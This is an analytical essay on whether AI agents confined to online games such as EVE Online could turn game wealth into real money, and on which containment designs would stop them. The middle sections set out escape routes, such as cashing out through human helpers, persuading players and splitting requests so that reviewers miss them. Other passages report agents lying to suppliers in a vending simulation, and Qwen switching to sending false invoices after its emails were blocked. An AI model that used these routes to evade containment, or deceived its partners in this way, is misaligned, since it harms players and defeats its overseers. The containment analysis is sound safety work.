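Changes within the game can also affect the price. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues cite research that found a correlation between the price of game money and the number of players on a server. If ISK becomes scarce for everybody, its official dollar price, set through PLEX, will rise along with the black-market price. Dividing the black-market price by the official price would remove some of this effect. A widening black-market discount would suggest that illicit sellers could supply ISK more easily, or that buyers were more afraid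 of bans.

Effective enforcement can even lower the price if it targets buyers. In 2014 EVE's operator planned to replace the warning for a first purchase of ISK with a seven-day ban, as EVE News 24's *Update from Team Security (graphs within!)* (2014) shows. Most buyers were newer players. A ban would presumably scare some of them off, and sellers would have to compete for the rest. Someone who looked only at the lower price might think the black market was thriving.

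The 2018 price rise is therefore decent evidence that selling ISK had become harder, but it doesn't show how much of the trade the operator had stopped. Higher prices also compensate the remaining sellers. In the farmer's budget formula, a 38.9 percent price increase makes up for losing 28 percent of output to bans.

### Stopping sales without catching the seller

In 2018, EVE's security team said that sellers' biggest problem was finding customers. Advertising in the game was risky because players reported it, so sellers used social media and online shops. Within a couple of months, the operator got more than 115 selling groups on social media shut down, without needing to know which characters held the ISK.

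Operators can also change the game itself. Valve's lock on Counter-Strike keys stopped one kind of transfer for everyone. In 2019 EVE's operator restricted its most demanding missions to paying subscribers, which made them more expensive for bot owners, and altered a ship that bots often used. It also temporarily removed the list of characters present in some parts of space, so bots could no longer see who else was there. The operator thought this hurt bots more than it had expected. All of these changes affected honest players too.

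### The IWantISK bans

Some of the largest flows have been publicly visible. IWantISK was a website where players could gamble with ISK. On 12 October 2016, EVE's operator banned players it linked to real-money trading through the site, and the amount of ISK in the game fell by 24.85 trillion almost overnight. The German gaming site Mein-MMO estimated that the bans had removed 25.77 trillion, because the total had been growing until then. This is about eight times what the operator took from illicit traders in all of October 2026.

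That much ISK would have cost between $303,000 and $405,000 at the official price. At the black-market prices of mid-2018, the players could have sold it for only $111,000 to $155,000, assuming they could find enough buyers. The estimate leaves out any wealth they may have had in ships and other goods.

A betting site has to be easy to find, and players could only transfer ISK to each other through the game, where the operator recorded it. But one of the banned players said the site had traded about 40 trillion ISK by the time the operator stopped it, though that figure may count the same ISK several times. Trading on that scale would still be hard to miss, so the operator presumably knew about the transfers but couldn't prove what they were for, because large one-sided payments are normal for a gambling site. After the bans, the operator announced that it would close all such sites.

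In a smaller but even more public case in August 2026, a popular streamer who had received an award from the operator offered ships during a live broadcast, in giveaways that viewers had to pay to enter. Viewers reported it the same day. Staff from several teams then traced where the ships had come from and where they went, and watched all 12 hours of the broadcast, according to a staff statement quoted in The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026).

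The operator decided that he had "absolutely exchanged spaceships for money" but was not running a business. At first it only dealt with the items, but after protests it added a temporary ban, reportedly of seven days. Sellers normally get a permanent ban, and The Nosy Gamer suspected favouritism. In October the operator tightened its rules to stop streamers from tying giveaways to paid support in any way (wilhelm2451 (2026), in *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion*). This sale took a lot of work to judge even though it was on video, so it would be impossible to investigate every suspicious gift as thoroughly.

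### When a language model is playing

A language model could evade detection methods based on repetition and silence. It can chat, join a guild and do something different each day, so it does not have to behave like the bots in Aion.

Players may not notice the agent either. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), people played chess and then had to pick out the AI player. They identified one language-model opponent in only 39 percent of trials, when guessing would have been right half the time. They recognised 83 percent of the games in which no AI was playing, so they weren't careless. A chess game offers fewer clues than months in a guild, but many players who report bots in EVE have only seen a ship fly past.

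Detection software does better if its designers know what to look for. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents using a web browser. Detectors that sorted visitors into people and bots missed 30 to 39 percent of the agents. Adding AI agents as a third category closed this gap. The detectors picked up traces of the software that operated the browser, regardless of how the agent reasoned.

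*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle and Laperdrix, 2026) reports that some web agents got past every anti-bot tool tested. But combining traces from the network and the browser made it possible to distinguish all the agents from people, and trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. A game operator could look for similar traces in the way an agent connects to its servers, though the study did not test games.

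Methods that trace gold transfers should work better against an agent, because it still has to transfer any gold it sells. But they were designed to find farms. Son and Kim's method excludes any character that doesn't closely resemble at least two others, so it would probably miss a single agent. It might catch a hundred copies of the same model if they all progressed through the game the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

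EVE's operator doesn't list AI agents separately in its ban reports. It counts any automated software that breaks its rules as macro use, so an agent playing without permission would be counted together with simple scripts.

An operator that has agreed to host an agent knows which account to watch and doesn't have to work out that the account is a bot. Staff could look into every large gift from that account, which they can't do for a whole game. They would still have to find out whether the player who received the ISK had paid somebody for it.

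## How far could AI agents do the same?

People who took money out of games had to play well, trade, win other players' trust and have somewhere to receive the payment. AI agents can now play well enough to gather game wealth. They make money in simulated trade, but lost money when researchers gave them real businesses to run in 2026. In experiments, they have persuaded people at least as well as humans do, although the participants only had to change their minds or pick an answer.

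### Playing for more than a day

An agent can play a game as a person does, by looking at the screen and pressing keys, or it can control its character through code. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that views the screen and responds with mouse movements and presses of 96 keys. The team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, in seven commercial games and three research worlds. It could then carry out tasks in games it had never seen, such as ASKA, in which players gather wood and stone to build a Viking village.

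The team says SIMA 2 substantially closes the gap with human players. But the team measured this on set tasks, including 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks in Minecraft, whereas a gold farmer has to earn steadily for weeks.

A longer test came in October 2026. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe how four agents running on a Google language model started with nothing in a new Minecraft world and killed the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. They played through code. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

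1. It wrote a short program, for example to walk to a certain spot and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks.
2. A free software library called Mineflayer made the character do it.
3. The agent read a text report of what had happened, including any error, and wrote the next program.

The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Much of what they did resembles work on a gold farm. They mined, smelted and built up supplies in shared chests. Within the first 15 minutes they had agreed who would do what, though nobody had assigned them roles. One agent later drowned while carrying all twelve items that open the final portal. It and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the items were and the minute they would vanish, and that agent recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

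The agents were not especially efficient. The four of them took 27 hours, or about 109 agent-hours, while a typical person finishes Minecraft's main story in 45 hours. They also had advantages that a human player lacks, because Mineflayer let them detect what was behind solid rock and found routes around obstacles for them. They played on Easy difficulty, and Faldor and colleagues describe only one run. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because two hobby projects that the researchers cite had recently killed the dragon with other AI systems.

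The Minecraft world had no market and no strangers who might trade with the agents or rob them. The agents also were not confined in the sense used here, because each ran on a cloud machine with web search. But none of their programs made a network request, so an agent limited to the game could probably do as well if it had the same code library and somewhere to keep notes.

### Making money in simulated and real shops

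Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent chooses what to stock, sets prices and negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ending the simulated year with an average of $15,515. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol ended with $14,428 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three made far more in simulated dollars than they cost to run in real ones, which was $810, $104 and $476 respectively. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

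Agents did much worse with real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that AI agents invented and ran themselves, including a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. A confined agent would not have this help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. The businesses ran for just over three days, which is little time to find customers.

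In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate credit card and $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. Five months later, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The simulation is probably the better guide to trading inside a game, because the agents with real businesses had to think of something people wanted and then get noticed. A player selling ore in EVE already has buyers on the market, and thousands of people already buy RuneScape gold with cash.

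The other players would be a bigger problem, because EVE allows them to trick each other and some have been practising for twenty years. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. An agent that became rich in EVE would attract these players, and it might lose its ISK long before it found a way to cash out.

### Persuading people

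In early experiments on AI persuasion, language models already did as well as people or better. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, its odds of increasing their agreement with its side were 81 percent higher than a human debater's. If a human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. Without the personal facts, it did about as well as a human.

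An agent that had played with somebody for months would know a lot more about them than that, but it is unclear how much this would help it persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), and found that personalising the arguments added little. How developers had trained and prompted a model mattered more. Talking with a model changed people's opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message it had written, which would help an agent that meets people through chat.

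Changing a political opinion costs people no money, but Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion with money at stake in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. People chose the answer they were steered towards 7.6 percentage points more often when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it was a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive even when arguing for wrong answers.

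None of these experiments tested whether a model could get somebody to open a payment account or run an errand. If the effect in the GPT-4 debates carried over to such favours, the odds of each person agreeing would rise by 81 percent. In the earlier example, an agent with ten close friends, each with a 5 percent chance of agreeing to help, found a helper about 40 percent of the time. With the higher odds, each friend's chance would be 8.7 percent, and the agent would find a helper about 60 percent of the time.

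An agent might not have to pretend to be human. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't establish whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had somebody else to ask before doing what an AI suggested.

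### When would an AI gold farm pay?

Faldor and colleagues estimate that the four agents' Minecraft win cost about $520. Dividing that by 109 agent-hours gives $4.77 an hour. These figures use the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon. At the standard price, the hourly cost doubles to $9.55.

In 2019, a Venezuelan gold farmer who gathered a million RuneScape gold an hour earned about 32 cents an hour, after the losses to bans and middlemen assumed earlier. An agent working at the same rate would therefore cost fifteen times what it earned, or thirty times at the standard price.

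That gap could close quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same held for playing games, an agent as good as the ones in the Minecraft run would cost this much:

| Price used | Cost per hour now | After one year | After two years |
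|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | $4.77 | 37 cents | 3 cents |
| Standard | $9.55 | 73 cents | 6 cents |

The agent breaks even after ln(hourly cost ÷ hourly earnings) ÷ ln(13) years, which is about 13 months at the introductory price and 16 at the standard one. The agent may also be slower than a person. In the Minecraft run, each character had a program running only about 40 percent of the time, and the rest went to reading results, thinking and writing code. If the agent gathered 40 percent as much gold as the farmer, it would break even after 17 months at the introductory price.

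These dates depend on a trend that Epoch AI measured on benchmarks, and actual prices move less smoothly. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent since launch, but that prices at OpenAI and Anthropic had spiked with new releases. An owner would save money only by keeping a model that was good enough instead of upgrading to each new one.

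Owners could cut costs sooner by choosing a cheaper model. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol made 93 percent as much as GPT-6 Astra for an eighth of the price. Owners could also have the agent call the model less often. The typical Minecraft program ran for 33.5 seconds. Programs cost about 19 cents each on average, mostly for the model's work in writing them and reading the results. If the agent could write one program that gathered gold for an hour without further help, that program would already cost less than the farmer's 32 cents.

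But by then the agent would mostly be running an ordinary bot. People have written bots for these games for more than twenty years, and by one estimate bots produced half of the game money that retailers sold around 2010. An AI farm would have to compete with them as well as with Venezuelans. It might find a niche where bots get banned quickly, because an agent that chats and varies its routine is harder to recognise. If many people set up AI farms, the extra gold would lower its price, delaying the break-even date for all of them.

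The cost of computing does not restrain a confined agent, because the agent does not pay it. If a laboratory runs one for research, each hour of gold farming costs the laboratory $4.77 and produces gold that somebody outside can sell. An agent that played without a break for 30 days at the farmer's rate would earn that person about $227 and cost the laboratory about $3,400. The $227 would leave the game despite the loss. A profit-seeking owner would not start such a farm, and the cost may eventually lead a laboratory to stop paying.

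### What an agent lacks, and what it has plenty of

The businesses that Andon Labs set up show what an agent cannot supply for itself. It has no legal identity, so a person or company has to open its bank account and sign its contracts. GPT-6.2 Astra even refused to accept websites' terms of service, according to Faisal. The two full-time workers whom Luna hired at the San Francisco shop are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The same article describes an agent at an Andon Labs café that advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. That agent could hire people once a company had agreed to be the employer.

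Luna has no body either, and the clerks who do the physical work don't always obey. One sometimes ignored its requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna also mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and kept asking him to remove it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot. A game agent that relied on an outside helper would have the same trouble, and without photographs like Luna's, it would have to trust the helper's account of what he had done.

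An agent has more time than any person. The hardest-working Venezuelans Verdict described played for 16 hours a day, whereas an agent can play for 24 without becoming less polite to beginners. But it may not use that time. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described an experiment in which seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost all of them spent most of that time in a sleep mode they had chosen themselves, one for more than 40 hours in a row, and they earned nothing.

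Owners can also run many copies of an agent. A hundred agents playing all month at the farmer's rate would earn about $22,700 if the price of gold didn't fall. But each copy needs its own game account, which somebody has to create and replace after a ban. Extra copies are more useful for making friends, since a hundred characters could each get to know ten players. The copies would still lack a bank account, but one helper who has one could collect the money for all of them.

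### Would an agent try to cash out unprompted?

Everyone who took money out of a game in the earlier cases wanted the money. The tests of AI agents don't show whether an agent would try to do the same without instructions. The Minecraft agents had nobody to sell to, the money in the vending simulation was imaginary, and the agents with real businesses were told to make a profit.

Even if nobody had ever caught an agent cashing out by itself, that would be weak evidence that agents don't do it. Suppose researchers watched ten agents in a game whose money sells for cash, and none tried to sell any. This would still happen about one time in twenty if each agent had a 26 percent chance of trying, so by the usual statistical standard the researchers could not rule out a rate that high. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they would need to watch about 300 agents and see none try. The absence of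 such cases from operators' ban reports is even weaker evidence. EVE's operator counts AI agents together with ordinary bots, so its figures could already include a case that nobody outside the company knows about.

There is better evidence that agents pursuing an assigned goal sometimes choose dishonest means that nobody suggested. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so the agents did not need to lie to do well.

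Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model in the experiment by Bottleneck Labs, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then began sending invoices through a payment service instead, billing strangers a total of more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Nobody paid, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. An agent confined to a game could not send an invoice, but it could demand ISK for protection or repairs it never provided. If the operator filtered its chat messages, it might put its offers in job listings, much as Qwen switched to invoices.

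An agent can behave badly inside a virtual world without affecting anything outside it, and reports of AI incidents can blur this distinction. In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran agents based on Gemini, Grok and other models in a virtual world for 15 days. Some committed arson, theft and assault, and some deleted themselves. *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies this as an incident, the category for events in which harm actually occurred. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, and the OECD says the monitor does not represent its official views.

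The explanation describes the fires as harm to "virtual communities and property." It mentions harm to people only as a possibility if similar agents were deployed in the real world, especially by armed forces. The experiment is a reason to worry about how such agents would behave if they had real power. But burning down a virtual building did not give them any, and it is no evidence either way about whether they could have reached anyone outside the virtual world.

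The same act could do real harm in another virtual world. If an agent in EVE destroyed a ship that a player had bought with PLEX, the player would lose something he had paid real money for, although he accepted that risk when he undocked. An agent could also affect the outside world without attacking or stealing from anyone in the game. It could mine all day, help beginners and give its ore to a friend who sold it for cash, and a monitor that looked for arson and theft would not detect the sale.

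## Which designs contain an agent, and how well?

A friend can sell an agent's ore for cash only if the friend is a real person and other players want the ore. A laboratory can remove either condition by keeping people out of the virtual world or by making its goods worthless outside it. Either change makes the agent easier to contain but takes away something researchers might want to study.

The table compares five designs. It assumes that the agent has no tools outside the game.

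| | Simulation with no people | Offline copy of a game, agents only | Live world, selected people, no transferable goods | Ordinary live game with trade and chat | World with goods on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of goods | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open, usually against the rules | Open, often with the designers' approval |
| Account transfer | Closed | Closed | Closed if the laboratory keeps the password | Open to whoever has the password | Open to whoever controls the wallet |
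| Contacts | Closed | Closed | Open, with participants | Open | Open |
| Outside messaging | Closed | Closed | Only if a participant passes messages on | Only if a player passes messages on | Only if a player passes messages on |
| Paid work | Closed | Closed | Unpaid favours only | Open, for game goods | Open, for goods or tokens |
| Possible outside helpers | Laboratory staff | Laboratory and operator staff | Participants and staff | Any player, and staff | Any player or token buyer, and staff |
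| Research value lost | Human behaviour and the detail of a real game | Human behaviour | Markets and large crowds | Little | Little |

A simulation can mislead the people who run it. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, the agents made thousands of dollars, but all 15 real businesses that agents ran for the company lost money.

An offline copy at least keeps a real game's rules. ISK from a private copy of EVE Online would be worthless to players, because only the records on the live servers count in the live game. Knowledge could still get out. If agents found a way to duplicate a valuable item, it would probably work in the live game too, and an employee who read the logs could use it there. Andrew Lakeman's thefts at Jagex show that staff can be tempted.

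The copy also needs inhabitants. It would cost about $117,000 an hour to replace the roughly 24,500 people logged in to EVE at any one time with agents as expensive as the ones that beat Minecraft. A laboratory would have to use a much smaller economy or simple scripted traders.

Closing off the game does not confine an agent that has other tools. The researchers behind the Minecraft run called its world "sandboxed" (Hawking, *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, 2026), but each agent ran on a cloud machine with web search. Test environments have also failed through their software, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

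In a design with selected people, a laboratory could recruit 50 players, tell them that some characters are AI agents and prevent anyone from transferring goods. If each player had a 1 percent chance of doing the agent a favour outside the game, the agent would find at least one helper about 40 percent of the time, which is not very safe. But the laboratory could afterwards interview everyone the agent had met, which nobody could do in an ordinary live game, and so measure how often contact in a game leads to action outside it.

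### Google DeepMind's plan for EVE

In 2026 Google DeepMind took a minority stake in Fenris Creations and began a research partnership with it. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, set out the plan for Google DeepMind:

1. Agents start in an offline instance of EVE Online, separate from live players.
2. The research moves to EVE Frontier, a survival game that Fenris is still developing, to study how people and agents can coexist.
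3. Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents to EVE Online and the shooting game EVE Vanguard only when their "capabilities are mature."

The researchers want agents that learn new skills without forgetting old ones, remember events for longer than today's models can, and plan over months or years. An offline copy should be enough for that. They also want to study negotiation, economics and social behaviour at scale, which is much harder without people.

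heise online's *"Eve Online": Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment* reports that Google DeepMind is limited to a local version of the game, so players need not fear interference from its agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG* says the early research will look at player behaviour on isolated servers. If this means using records of real players, information would flow from the live game into the test world. That might raise privacy questions, but it would not give an agent a way to leave the test world.

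These safeguards are strong because they do not depend on how the agent behaves. The plans for Frontier are much vaguer. In their post, Moufarek and Bolton do not define "mature" or say who would decide when agents have reached that point. They also do not mention limits on trade, checks on chat or a procedure for stopping an agent that causes trouble.

Fenris would presumably have to intervene if an agent harmed its players, but it has a financial interest in the research. The deal brought it millions, according to Tom's Hardware, soon after it paid $120 million to become independent of its owner, Pearl Abyss. An outside body with the power to halt the experiment would not have that conflict of interest.

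Players seem to have objected little, according to Feedbagel's *EVE Online's Google DeepMind partnership faces little player backlash*, which only summarises a longer article. One Tom's Hardware reader asked whether the companies were trying to create a malicious AI, since people behave worse in games than in real life. The worry is reasonable, because players can succeed in EVE through deceit and scams.

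A model that learns to cheat its trading partners in an isolated, offline copy may keep the habit when its developers use it elsewhere. Moufarek and Bolton say they hope to apply what they learn in games to real-world problems. None of the five designs prevents the habit from carrying over, so the developers would have to test the trained model for dishonesty before giving it another job.

One Google system, Aura Guidance, already advises new EVE players. It uses Gemini models and bases its advice on earlier questions and answers from the game's help channel. Moufarek and Bolton describe it as giving guidance rather than playing, so it presumably has no ISK to offer anyone.

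### Can players sell Frontier's goods?

The studio designed EVE Frontier to let players take value out of the game, but there is no public evidence that they can officially do so yet. The game runs on Sui, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain and anyone can read).

An older version of EVE Frontier's *FAQ* describes two main currencies. Players would make ordinary purchases with LUX, which they could not exchange outside the game. However, they could swap LUX on an in-game exchange for $EVE, a token they could exchange outside the game. An agent could therefore earn LUX by playing, swap it for $EVE and send the tokens to somebody who would sell them for dollars.

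The FAQ compares this exchange with the one between ISK and PLEX in EVE Online, but players have no official way to sell PLEX for cash.

The studio presented this openness as an advantage. Its chief executive, Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, promised to remove "currency controls" in CCP Games' *First Update to EVE Frontier's Economic Policy Starts Today* (2025). Raptor Group's *EVE Frontier partners with Mysten Labs*, a page on an investor's website, goes further and says the studio will not prohibit transactions inside or outside the game.

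In an interview for *The new EVE survival MMO is using blockchain tech*, Pétursson defended the risks by comparing joining Frontier with climbing Mount Everest and saying that consenting adults can do dangerous things. That is a fair answer to a player who might lose money on a token, but it does not cover people who never joined the game and might be harmed by something an agent paid a player to do.

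Progress on the plans has been slow. In March 2026 the studio moved Frontier to Sui's test network, according to Live Bitcoin News' *EVE Frontier Completes Sui Testnet Migration and Opens Modding to Builders*. Developers use test networks to try out software, and the tokens on them are not meant to have any value. EVE Frontier's whitepaper schedules the launch of $EVE on the main network for the next phase.

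The newer version of EVE Frontier's *FAQ* still describes the public ledger but no longer mentions $EVE or LUX, and it gives no launch date. The studio may have dropped the token or just stopped advertising it. Until launch, the studio wipes the server at the end of each testing period, called a Cycle. Players could still pay each other privately for a ship, but few would pay much for one that the next wipe will delete.

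### Would research agents hold any?

Neither company appears to have said whether research agents would hold tokens or other goods in Frontier. An agent could hardly play without some goods, because everything in the game requires fuel, but it might not need tokens. Under the whitepaper's plan, players need $EVE tokens to buy the advanced mining lenses that lead to the best fuels, so an agent without tokens would have to get the lenses or fuel from other players or do without.

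In the whitepaper's example, a lens normally costs five tokens, but the studio caps its price at $5. If tokens trade at $2, the player pays 2.5 tokens. An agent that bought ten lenses at that price would spend $50 of somebody's money. The cap protects players from a rising token price but does not limit how many tokens they can take out of the game.

If Google DeepMind's agents joined Frontier before $EVE launched, they would be in a live world whose goods have little value outside it. The launch could suddenly give those goods outside value, even if the agents stayed the same. The companies could avoid this by keeping the agents on a separate server, or by letting them spend tokens only on sales run by the game and not send tokens to players.

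### What a public ledger changes

Players in Frontier can write programs, and so can an agent confined there. Outside teams can write code for turrets, stargates and storage units in the live game (Sui, 2026). Sui held a contest for this work in March, with prizes worth $80,000. An agent with the same tools could offer people functions they wanted as well as goods.

An agent could also make more credible offers of payment. The whitepaper describes storage units that hand out items when a player proves they have completed a task. In EVE Online, a player who did a job for an agent would have to trust it to pay, but here the storage unit's program would pay automatically. The program could only pay for tasks that leave proof it can check, such as delivering ore to a base in the game, so it could not pay someone for talking to a neighbour about a delivery.

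The ledger records each object's ownership history, so outside researchers could trace an agent's goods without asking Fenris for data. In EVE Online, only the operator can trace goods this way. The whitepaper also describes a planned privacy tool that lets players choose who sees their activities, which would make monitoring harder unless the agent could not use it.

An operator may be able to see a transfer without being able to stop it. EVE Online announced that its operator had confiscated everything IWantISK held in the game. But the whitepaper promises Frontier's players a wallet that nobody else can access, and basic rules that even the developers cannot change. If the studio keeps those promises, it will have to build any limits on agents into the game before the agents arrive.

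EVE Frontier's game director would rather design for automation than police it, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier's game director is thinking about AI agents*. He considers detecting bots an endless arms race, so he wants an action to use the same amount of fuel and carry the same risk whether a person or a machine chose it. For example, he would discourage people from playing several characters at once by making flying so demanding that they can attend to only one.

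That might work on people, but each copy of an agent has its own attention. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a 320-kilometre race that the studio has already run with AI pilots. Equal fuel costs would make an agent's gold farming more expensive but wouldn't affect what it said to other players.

Fenris now has fewer people to work on these problems. In November it cut nine jobs from the Frontier team. The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026) uses an AI model's estimate that the team had 40 to 60 people, which would make the cut 15 to 23 percent. Fenris says the game remains in active development and that the cuts will give the work more focus.

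### Binding goods to an account

If an operator binds an item to an account, the owner can use it but can't give it to anyone. Valve's lock on Counter-Strike keys worked this way, and nobody has published evidence that it reduced fraud.

Binding all items to their owners would mostly move the trade to accounts and services, as has happened with skill levels in RuneScape. A laboratory can prevent the sale of its agent's account by keeping the password. It can't as easily stop players from valuing the agent's help in a fight, and a player might do the agent a favour in return.

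If goods are bound to an agent, it can't give or sell them to other players, so the laboratory would learn little about markets. Binding suits research on planning or teamwork better.

### Delays and caps

A delay gives staff time to examine a transfer before the goods arrive. The best evidence for delays is the fraud Linden Lab suffered when it tried paying Second Life users in real time.

The effect of a delay depends on whether anyone reviews transfers during it. If staff had a 10 percent chance each day of spotting a bad transfer, they would catch 10 percent of bad transfers with a one-day hold and 52 percent with a seven-day hold. If nobody looked, a seller would receive everything a week later, and after the first week a farm that sold gold daily would earn as much per day as before.

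Delays would also interfere with ordinary play. A pilot in EVE who needs a replacement ship for tonight's battle can't wait until next week. A laboratory could apply the delay only to its own agents, but then other players would have a reason to buy from someone else.

Transfer caps limit the damage even if nobody is watching. Suppose a game let each account transfer 10 million RuneScape gold a day. At 49.5 cents per million, one account could sell at most about $149 worth a month. An agent that gathered a million an hour without a break would produce about $356 worth a month, so the cap would block the sale of more than half of it.

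A farmer could open more accounts and, with 100, sell up to $14,850 a month. This is less of a problem for a laboratory, which decides how many accounts its agents have and can apply one cap to their combined total. It could also set the cap far lower. Players are used to such limits on the Grand Exchange, though those apply to purchases, not gifts.

Capping an agent's money does not limit its ability to persuade people. With a cap of $5 a day, the agent could still save up a $25 reward in five days, and it could ask for a favour without offering anything.

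### Reversible trades

Operators can already reverse many transfers, but when EVE's operator takes back ISK that a player bought for real money, the seller keeps the cash. The threat of losing the ISK may discourage buyers, but reversal comes too late to stop what a helper does with the money.

A promise to reverse trades for a fixed period, such as a week, would lead careful buyers to pay only after that period, or to ask a marketplace to hold their money until then. Others would prefer sellers with a good reputation, because a dishonest seller could take the cash and then claim that somebody had stolen the item. Large, established sellers would probably take business from newcomers, and an agent's helper would be a newcomer unless he already sold game goods.

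Reversal works best when a laboratory wants to undo something an agent did by mistake. If another player tricked the agent into giving away a valuable ship, staff could return the ship before it changed hands again. They could not undo a phone call that player had made for the agent, or make him forget a conversation.

### Separate currencies for agents

A laboratory could give its agents a currency that they can't exchange for the players' money. This barrier fails if any chain of trades leads from the agents' currency to something people will pay cash for. For example, an agent might use the agents' currency to buy ore from another agent and then sell the ore to a player for ISK.

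The chain can be very short. Under Frontier's old plan, one swap turned LUX into a token that players could sell. To make a separate currency work, the operator would have to block exchanges of goods as well as money. Agents could trade freely with each other, but anything they made or bought would have to stay among them.

That would let researchers study a market of agents inside a world that people also inhabit. Roblox similarly refuses to pay out Robux earned from trading, but its rule applies only at the cash-out, which Roblox controls. EVE's operator has no cash-out to control, so it would have to track the agents' goods through every trade.

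A complete barrier would prevent the agents from buying anything from people. If researchers wanted to see how human traders respond to AI competitors, they would have to allow some trade between them, which they could cap. For example, the agents together might be allowed to sell players up to $5 worth of ore a day.

### What an operator can do by changing prices

An operator can also reduce the value of game wealth without identifying who holds it. On 23 October 2025, Valve let Counter-Strike players exchange five high-grade (Covert) skins for one random item, which might be a rare knife or pair of gloves. Knives and gloves fell in price because they became easier to get, according to Tampere University's *How Valve is trying to re-shape the Counter-Strike skin ecosystem*. The cheaper skins that players could exchange rose in price.

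The article cites an estimate that the market lost more than $2 billion, slightly above Marinotti's figure. This was a fall in market value, not cash, but an individual could still lose a lot. Suppose two players each owned a knife worth $1,000. One sold hers for cash the day before the change, and the other kept his, which then fell to $500. He lost $500, while she lost nothing because her buyer took the loss instead.

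Repricing also hurts honest collectors, and it would have enriched an agent that happened to own the cheaper skins. The Tampere article argues that Valve wanted to bring trade back to Steam from outside websites, where Valve earns no commission, but that is the writer's interpretation. To devalue an agent's savings, an operator would need to act before the agent's helper sold them.

### Approving an agent's messages

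None of the controls on goods stop the agent from talking to other players. A laboratory could require a person to approve each message before another player receives it. Software filters, like those on Roblox, can remove phone numbers and links, but a request for an ordinary favour need not contain either.

No published study appears to have measured how well human approval works in a game. Reviewing every message would take a lot of time. An agent that sent one message a minute would produce 1,440 a day, and a reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each would need six hours to read them. That might be reasonable for one agent but not for a hundred, and reviewers would probably become careless after reading thousands of similar messages.

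Reviewers would also need to see whole conversations, because "Could you do that tomorrow?" may refer to a mining trip or to something a player has agreed to do at work. An agent might also split a request into parts that each look harmless, a risk the JURIST article warned about with errands on RentAHuman. Researchers could test reviewers by mixing a few staged requests for outside favours into ordinary chat and counting how many the reviewers stop.

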